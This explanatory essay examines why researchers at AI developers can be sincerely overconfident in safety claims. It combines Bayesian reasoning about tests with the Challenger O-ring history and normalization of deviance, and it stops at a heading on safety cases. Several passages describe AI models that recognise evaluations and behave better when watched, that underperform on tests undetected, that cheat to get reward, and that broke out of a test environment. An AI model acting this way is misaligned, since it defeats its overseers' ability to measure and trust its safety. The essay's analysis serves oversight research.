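# Sincere but unfounded confidence in safety claims among researchers at AI developers

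## What makes confidence in a safety claim unfounded

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, a safeguard or a test environment will not cause a given harm, or that the risk of that harm is below a stated level. AI developers publish many such claims. The people who write them usually know the system better than anyone else and also have a stake in the answer. They can be honest and still be more certain than their evidence justifies. Psychologists, sociologists and accident investigators have studied this kind of error for decades, mostly outside AI.

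On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the safeguards on Astra, a model it was about to release, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. As evidence for its claim, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a "honeypot" test, which gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and a chance to cheat by attacking the security infrastructure around it. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

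OpenAI's belief is justified only if the tests covered the harms in question, the safeguards run wherever people use the model, and an unsafe Astra would have done worse on the tests than the real one did. Sol's 56% failure rate supports the third condition, because it shows that the honeypot can expose a model with Sol's habits. If Astra shared those habits, and each run were independent, the chance of even ten clean runs in a row would be about 1 in 3,700. But an Astra that cheats only when it believes the setting is real would have passed any number of runs, and Sol's failures can't be used to estimate how likely Astra is to behave this way.

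### Who writes safety claims and who checks them

The standard OpenAI applied to Astra comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do serious damage and so needs stronger protection. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, where OpenAI placed Astra, the same standard also applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

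Two days after making the claim, OpenAI released Astra with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as harder to jailbreak than Sol and better aligned, meaning less inclined to act against what its developers and users intend. It also acknowledges that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when told to do so.

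Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes system cards, and in February 2026 it began publishing risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not the company releases a new model. A system card concentrates on a newly released model, while a risk report covers all the models the company has deployed, some that it uses only internally, and the safeguards around them. Risk reports grade each kind of catastrophic risk in words. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), graded the risk of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same grade to the risk that they would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon.

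Anthropic's experts draft these reports and colleagues look for weaknesses in them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusion. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for outside review when the August 2026 report came out, and he thought it should next time.

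In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) object to developers defining, running and enforcing the evaluations that should constrain them. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Part of the problem is that people gain the expertise to evaluate AI systems by building them, so that expertise is concentrated at the developers.

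### Wrong, unfounded and insincere

Confidence in a safety claim is unfounded when it exceeds what the evidence supports, even if the claim turns out to be true. A claim can also be false or insincere, and it can have any one of these three faults without the others. For example, well-founded confidence will sometimes be followed by a failure, because an engineer who puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 100, on excellent evidence, will still see it in about one case in a hundred.

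METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a case of roughly this kind. It reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers another part of the February report, says that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

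Confidence in a safety claim can be unfounded even if no harm follows. Anthropic had listed classifiers, which check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, among the safeguards behind its risk grade for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the blocking filters had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody could have found misuse without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic did go back, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still changed its February grade from very low to low. The apparent lack of harm does not make the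 original grade better founded, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk when it assigned the grade.

Unfounded confidence is different from insincerity. A claim is sincere if the people who make it believe it about as strongly as they state it. Marketing copy often fails this test, and critics use the word "safetywashing", after greenwashing, for presenting a product or a line of research as safe for the sake of reputation. Published text seldom shows whether a claim is sincere. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They found no procedure in any of them for putting probabilities on risks, and no adequate allowance for tests that miss a danger. They suspect that commercial pressure explains the gaps, since an honest estimate of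 the total risk would make continued development look reckless. They may be right, but people who had talked themselves into optimism would write much the same documents as people who were hiding their pessimism.

Better evidence comes from what people wrote when they expected no audience, such as emails and meeting notes that an inquiry later obtains. Private conduct is also useful evidence. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for its own coding while grading the risk of sabotage as very low. A company that secretly expected sabotage would probably not have done that, though the model was useful enough that a worried company might have taken the chance. Later admissions count for most when they are damaging and nobody forced them. Zvi had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. Internal disagreement is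 also a good sign, since people rarely argue in private over a grade that they regard as publicity. According to a review quoted by The Next Web, a decision in August to raise another risk grade "was genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic had commissioned the review from one of its own models, which had access to internal messages. However, an admission in August is weaker evidence of what the authors believed in February.

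A sincere belief that something is safe can still lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues contrast the "amoral calculator", who weighs up a safety violation and goes ahead, with the honest but mistaken belief behind the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced that belief to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it.

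### How honest people become too sure

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of all the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely, about nine in ten happen. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in one direction, but psychologists have used the word for several different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them in 2008:

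- Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student believes that he got five quiz answers right when he got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. A student thinks that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is excess certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

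These errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own results but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without relying on vanity. After a quiz, people have a rough idea of their own score and a rougher idea of everyone else's, so they shift both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and shift the guess about others more. Suppose a student expected five out of ten and everybody, including her, scored nine. She might guess eight for herself and six for the rest, which would underestimate her score but overestimate her rank. Overprecision does not reverse in this way, since some ways of asking the question reduce it but do not produce underprecision.

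A team that thinks its filter stops 99% of attacks when it stops 90% is overestimating. Overplacement could affect comparisons like the one in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which described Mythos 5 as showing more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. Overprecision is probably the biggest worry in a grade like "very low", which leaves little room for dangers that the authors have not thought of. Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but do not know how to allow for them properly. Zvi makes a similar complaint about the August risk report, saying that Anthropic concedes a version of his objection at several points without changing its conclusion. Anthropic did change its misalignment grade from very low to low, explaining in a September system card that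 recent incidents had made it less certain.

Nobody can score the calibration of grades such as "very low", because no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" and catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers even when they are guesses. Some object that critics would attack the numbers, but Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them.

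Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one would like to reach, usually without noticing. Moore and Healy's students, by contrast, need not have wanted any particular answer. A team that hopes to release a model next week may search an alarming test result for bugs but accept a reassuring one on the first run. The team does not feel dishonest, because checking a strange result is good practice. Experimenters have produced the same bias just by giving people a stake in a judgement.

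### What a passed test is worth

Since the track record is missing, the grounds for a safety claim have to come from the evidence itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh it. In its odds form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a team that is 90% sure its model is safe before testing (odds of 9 to 1). A safe model would pass the test suite 95% of the time. How much a pass should reassure the team depends on how often an *unsafe* model would pass.

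| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Odds of "safe" after a pass | Probability of "safe" after a pass | Probability of "safe" after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 10.7 to 1 | about 91% | about 69% |
| 10% | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 | 85.5 to 1 | about 99% | about 33% |

The team sees the same clean result in both rows. If unsafe models pass the test 80% of the time, that result raises the team's confidence only from 90% to about 91%. The team may have good reasons for the initial 90%. Anthropic's February case on sabotage, for example, began with its experience of previous models and the incentives in training. But a team that goes from 90% to 99% because of this weak test has unfounded confidence, even if its model is safe.

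More tests help only if they can fail separately. Ten independent passes on the weak test would raise the team's confidence to about 98%. But if an unsafe model would pass all ten for the same reason, the last nine passes add no evidence beyond the first.

The same arithmetic applies to a period of use without major incidents. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had already been public for weeks without one. Those weeks are strong evidence that the model does not misbehave at every opportunity, but only weak evidence that it would behave well in rare, high-stakes situations. Barkett and colleagues list "false assurance from prior success" among the mechanisms by which organisations drift towards failure.

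The first column of the table is the hard one to fill in, because researchers need unsafe models to measure how often such models pass. OpenAI had one in Sol, more or less by accident, and researchers can also deliberately build flawed models.

### Evaluation awareness

METR defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. An unsafe model that notices the test can behave well until the test ends, which moves a good test towards the 80% row. Suppose an unsafe model passes only 10% of the time when it thinks the test is real work, and always passes when it recognises the test. If it recognises half of the tests, its overall pass rate is 55%, and a pass raises the team's confidence that the model is safe from 90% to 94% instead of 99%. If it recognises about 78% of them, its pass rate reaches 80%, and the strong test is no more informative than the weak one.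 A safe model passes either way, so the team can't detect the change from the results.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model remarked on being in an evaluation significantly more than earlier models had. In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee future safety levels, partly because the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

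An experiment in Anthropic's August risk report, which Zvi recounts, comes close to measuring the effect. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means, so that it would exploit flaws in how a task is graded. It cheated at a high rate on a set of coding problems called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers framed the same problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test called for honesty. Before that training, the model cheated about as often under either framing. The researchers announced the test here, whereas in an ordinary evaluation the model would have to work out that it was being tested.

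In August, Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Zvi disagrees, arguing that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. In terms of the table, he has the stronger argument, because the figure that matters is the pass rate among unsafe models, and those models have a reason to act on noticing a test. Awareness could distort that rate a lot even if it has little effect on the results of models in general.

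Tests that look like ordinary work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In the honeypots, the figure was 56% for Sol and zero for Astra. The two tests measure different behaviour, so the difference between their results does not prove that Astra recognised the honeypots, but it is a reason to put less weight on the zero.

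## The Challenger launch: how engineers came to accept a warning sign

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The night before, engineers who worked on its booster rockets had argued for a delay. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, gathered nine years of memos, briefing charts and test reports and questioned many of the people who had written them. Few disasters have left so much evidence of what people believed about the risk beforehand.

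The Commission traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster. Each booster reached the launch site in segments, which workers stacked so that the rim of one fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The joints at the nozzle also had a pair of rings. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the steel case and destroy the shuttle. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings.

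### From design fault to acceptable risk

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joint more tightly on the O-rings, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems and scheduled no tests to check. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract for NASA, thought the design unacceptable. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

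NASA classified the joint in 1980 as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the second O-ring. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the joint had opened.

The first damage in flight came a year later. After the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring. No field joint on any recovered booster showed deeper erosion of a primary ring. Managers did not mention the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

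By December 1982 further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not work, and they removed the "R" from the joint's rating. Shuttle rules required a system like this to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver, which NASA granted in March 1983. Many of those involved still believed in the backup. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager at the time, told the Commission that he had approved the waiver assuming that both seals would work in most cases. When asked whether experience had shown this, he said he knew of no experience that had.

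The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Marshall concluded that the erosion was no reason to hold up later launches. A joint whose designers had allowed for no erosion now had an erosion limit, with a margin of about 5%. (Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.)

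The engineers were also making the damage more likely. Before each flight, technicians checked the joint by pumping air between the two rings. Putty could mask a leaking ring during this check, so Thiokol and Marshall raised the air pressure on the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the Commission's table of flights, field joints showed heat damage on one of the nine flights before the change and six of the fifteen after it. Both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that the primary ring could seal.

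In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas blew past the primary O-rings in two field joints and, for the first time, heated a secondary O-ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol sent Marshall's shuttle office an 18-page analysis, which had been reduced to a single chart with no mention of temperature by the top-level review. Thiokol then tested how well an O-ring could stay in contact with a metal surface that moved away from it, as the surfaces of the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

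The damage was worse on a flight that April. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. When Thiokol discovered this in June, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's rules, no shuttle could fly until the problem was resolved or someone had given sufficient grounds for believing that it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row. He reasoned that the weaker leak check used on that nozzle had missed a defective ring, and that a check at 200 pounds of pressure would catch the next one. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, later suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too.

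By now some Thiokol engineers were frightened. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to his vice-president in July that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened an October report on delays to the O-ring task force with the word "HELP!" But in August, programme managers from Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In December Brian Russell, a task force member, wrote a memo listing 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's head of engineering had wanted old items off the list. On 23 January 1986 staff recorded the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so the launch constraint did not come up in the reviews for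 Challenger.

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". But each time they accepted it, they also had a technical argument, almost always based on a test or calculation that seemed to justify one more flight.

### The night of 27 January

The forecast for the launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon preparing charts, and at 8:45 p.m. Florida time they joined a telephone conference with Marshall's managers. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. Boisjoly explained that cold, stiff rubber would move into place more slowly, so gas might get past the first ring when the second could no longer seal. When asked to put a number on the danger, he said that he couldn't,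 but that it was "away from goodness in the current data base".

Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that a limit of 53°F might keep the shuttle grounded until April.

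Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until it was clear that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, the most senior executive present, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

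Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. In every earlier review, Marshall had made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The reversal mattered because the evidence was thin. "I can't quantify it" is a reason to delay a launch when engineers have to show that the launch is safe, but not when they have to show that it is dangerous.

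Each side also reassured the other. Hardy relied on Thiokol to object if there was real danger. Lund heard how strongly Marshall disagreed and began to wonder what he had missed. At the end, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had further comments, and nobody spoke.

### What the flight record showed about temperature

The cold flight of January 1985 was the engineers' main example. Someone on the call replied that a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, had also let soot past its rings. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and had spread further, but he had no other data. The managers looked only at flights with damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern.

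They left out the flights without damage. By the Commission's count, three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. This count covers only the field joints, and one of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so the condition of its O-rings is unknown. The Commission's table of flights allows a recount without that flight. The last column gives the chance that all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones if damage were distributed among flights at random.

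| Damage counted | Flights at 63°F or below | Flights at 66°F or above | Chance of this if temperature had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | about 1 in 250 |
| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | about 1 in 9 |
| Field joints, only flights with the 200-pound leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | about 1 in 90 |

The last row compares only flights with the same leak check, because all four cold flights came after the check was changed, and that change could have caused the damage by itself. The cold flights still did worse. The pattern is much weaker with the nozzles included, but the engineers were worried that night about the field joint, where the second ring was least dependable.

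Mulloy had some evidence for his position. Three test motors had fired at 40°F to 49°F without damage to their rings, and two small-scale tests suggested that a ring would seal at 30°F. But technicians had smoothed out the putty before the motor firings, which they could not do on a shuttle, and the tests at 30°F did not use a real joint. The joints on Challenger were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

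Neither side had plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. The engineers reached the right conclusion from a poor selection of their own data, and they might have won the argument with a better selection.

### Did the managers believe it was safe?

Diane Vaughan, whose term "normalization of deviance" comes from this case, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers broke few rules and believed the joint was an acceptable risk. She rejected the "amoral calculator" account, in which they knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule.

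Part of her explanation is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who dealt with the joint year after year. Whenever the joint surprised them, they investigated, found a reason to think the damage was limited, wrote that reason into the official record, and started from it when making the next decision. The signs of danger were also less clear at the time than they look now. Several flights without damage followed the erosion of 1981. The cold of January 1985 seemed exceptional, since Thiokol described it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By late 1985, damage was so common that people expected it and learned little from another case.

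Production pressure, the influence of schedules and costs on safety decisions, affected what this group considered reasonable. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely because its design was the cheapest to build and fly. The 1983 waiver came less than a week before a launch. Two officials said NASA approved it so the flight could go ahead, though the man who signed it denied any connection.

Vaughan calls the remaining part structural secrecy, meaning that safety information gets lost through division of labour and reporting lines without anyone hiding it. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the Commission that news of the O-rings could have reached him in several ways but did not. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports about it. Marshall dealt directly with headquarters over new booster cases for testing the joints, so Aldrich never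 saw the spending. None of the four senior officials whom the Commission asked, including Aldrich, knew on the morning of the launch that Thiokol had objected.

There is considerable evidence that the people who accepted the O-ring erosion were sincere. Boisjoly's main chart that night was unchanged from the August briefing, where it had helped explain why Thiokol was still flying, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" for flights in normal conditions. So even the strongest opponent of the launch had accepted the erosion until the weather turned cold. Mulloy had ordered a full review of O-ring damage after the cold flight of January 1985, and had imposed the launch constraint himself. A manager trying to hide the danger would have been unlikely to do either. It is also hard to see what a manager would have gained by knowingly risking a shuttle, since losing one would harm NASA and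 Thiokol far more than a delay.

The obvious objection to Vaughan's account is that it excuses managers who had clear warnings, and participants' testimony partly supports this objection. Boisjoly said that management was under heavy pressure to launch and that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's tested range. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the Commission's overall view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

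Vaughan's account is compatible with the accusation "should have known" but not with "had known." It works best for the years from 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers accepted the damage together. It explains less about the thirty minutes in which Thiokol's managers, who had just heard an important customer reject their advice, overruled engineers who had worked in the same culture. Lund's testimony suggests motivated reasoning more than a deliberate gamble, because he describes starting to answer the wrong question without noticing. But he was defending himself after seven deaths, so his testimony is weaker evidence than a memo from before the launch would be. Even if he was sincere, he and his colleagues could have asked why the burden of proof had shifted.

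### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

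Past flights did not support that figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

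Engineers also disagreed with one another about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. The managers' figure was again 1 in 100,000. Engineers were evidently not always cautious, especially about their own product.

How much should 24 successful flights have told anyone? Suppose that every flight carries the same risk and that the flights are independent:

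- If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99999²⁴, or about 99.98%.
- If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%.

The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.27. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible should have moved from 50% to 56% confidence in the managers' figure. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 flights without a loss. Even with an 11.7% risk of failure per flight, there would be a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 12%. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

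Even this arithmetic makes Mulloy's argument from 24 flights look stronger than it was, because none of those flights had launched at 31°F. It also treats every safe landing as the same kind of evidence, although some of the boosters had come back with damaged seals.

Feynman objected in particular to officials' claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". They based it on tests in which a ring failed only when a cut went as deep as its radius, since erosion on the cold flight had gone a third of that way. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry. Even if the bridge still stands, it has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. The model behind the erosion limit was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve.

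Feynman found a similar drift in how NASA treated cracks in the main engines' turbine blades. Engineers at first let an engine run for half as long as two test engines had run without failing. They ended up letting blades run for as long as the earliest known cracks had taken to appear. When this looked too generous, NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade, so no engine had yet failed. Feynman thought the new definition might be reasonable, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, but nobody had shown that cracks always grew slowly enough.

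### Why a near miss feels like a success

A near miss ought to change an estimate of risk more than an uneventful flight does. Suppose a sound joint would show erosion on one flight in 50 and a dangerous joint on one flight in two. Each flight that lands with an eroded O-ring then makes the odds that the joint is dangerous 25 times higher, even though nobody gets hurt.

People tend to treat a near miss like a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and clearly differently after a failure. Both the students and the NASA staff did this, so experience of spaceflight did not prevent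 it.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all the participants data on failures but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses felt safer and chose the riskier option more often. This can be reasonable, since surviving a hazard can be evidence that a system is robust, but it is a mistake when people take comfort from the outcome without asking how much of it was luck. The experiments show that the bias can arise without a schedule, a customer or a chain of command, although they involved individuals making judgements on paper and cannot show how a real engineering team would argue about a near miss. Tinsley has since written that organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

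Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia. Insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way home. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and engineers had come to treat it mainly as a repair problem. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the investigation board's judgement that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board was repeatedly struck by parallels with Challenger. However, Vaughan testified to the board and worked on its report, so its use of her ideas does not independently confirm them.

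NASA had redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office after 1986, and for a while people were more careful. The board did not expect this to last. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that it had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It recommended an independent engineering authority because it saw the loss of checks and balances within NASA as the organisational cause of the accident.

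Similar cases have occurred in other industries. In 2023, Nejc Sedlar and three colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, Sedlar's team found consistent evidence of it in every sector, which supports the view that the pattern is not peculiar to NASA. But the review was qualitative and drew on studies that had applied Vaughan's concept, often because something had already gone wrong. Researchers would also need to study organisations that normalized deviance without coming to harm to learn how often the pattern ends in disaster.

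### Drift or learning at AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied Vaughan's idea to AI developers. They describe production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight, in which a regulator and an industry grow so used to cooperating that trust replaces checking. They illustrate these mechanisms with Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators routinely handled small faults informally and did not recognise a dangerous combination of them. They argue that all four mechanisms now operate at AI developers, which are young companies with no long record of safe practice to compare themselves with.

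The evidence that Barkett and colleagues give varies in strength. Oversight is the easiest to document, since developers' own policies set out who tests the models and who decides. On secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products had taken priority. These accounts are first-hand, but people who leave in protest are not a fair sample of the staff. The claim about production pressure has weaker support. They hold that the burden of proof has already shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite in support were published in 2018 or earlier, so those works cannot describe how today's developers decide on a release. By contrast, there is sworn testimony about the hour in which the burden shifted before the Challenger launch. On false assurance, they cite OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which models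 under evaluation broke out of their test environment.

They acknowledge several limits to the argument. They chose their three disasters because the records were good, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Engineers could measure an eroded O-ring with a gauge, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI developers also talk about these dangers far more than NASA did. The most important limit is that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions.

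Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from drift by studying how each developer's safety policy changes between versions. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive, while clauses that let it relax its safeguards when competitors do should become more entrenched. Researchers could begin now because the policy versions are already published.

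The test would be hard to run cleanly. A rival's release adds competitive pressure, but it can also bring new information about what models can do. Good evidence may justify loosening a rule that was too strict, and a company that wants a looser rule can usually find some safety finding to cite. There are also few developers and few revisions to compare. It would help if the people judging whether a revision was stricter did not know when it appeared or what competitors were doing at the time.

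The Challenger case also shows that official documents can become stricter while practice stays the same. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, and in 1985 Marshall imposed a launch constraint. A researcher who read only those two decisions would have counted both as learning, since each followed new safety information and tightened the official position, but the shuttle kept flying on waivers. A study of AI developers would therefore need to cover both the policies that companies publish and the exceptions they grant themselves, which outsiders can see far less of.

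## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written by people who already believed

On the night before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to delay ended up having to prove that flying was unsafe. One way to prevent this is to forbid anyone to operate a dangerous system until they have made a written argument that it is safe, which engineers call a safety case. British regulators have applied this rule to one industry after another since the 1980s.

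Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The people writing a safety case normally start from a list of hazards. For each hazard, they state what would count as dealing with it adequately, then cite the tests, calculations or records that support the claim that this standard has been met. To argue that they have dealt adequately with the risk of fire in one compartment of an aircraft, they might show that fuel cannot get in, nothing inside is hot enough to ignite it, and the crew could put out a fire if one started.

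### Why British regulators adopted safety cases

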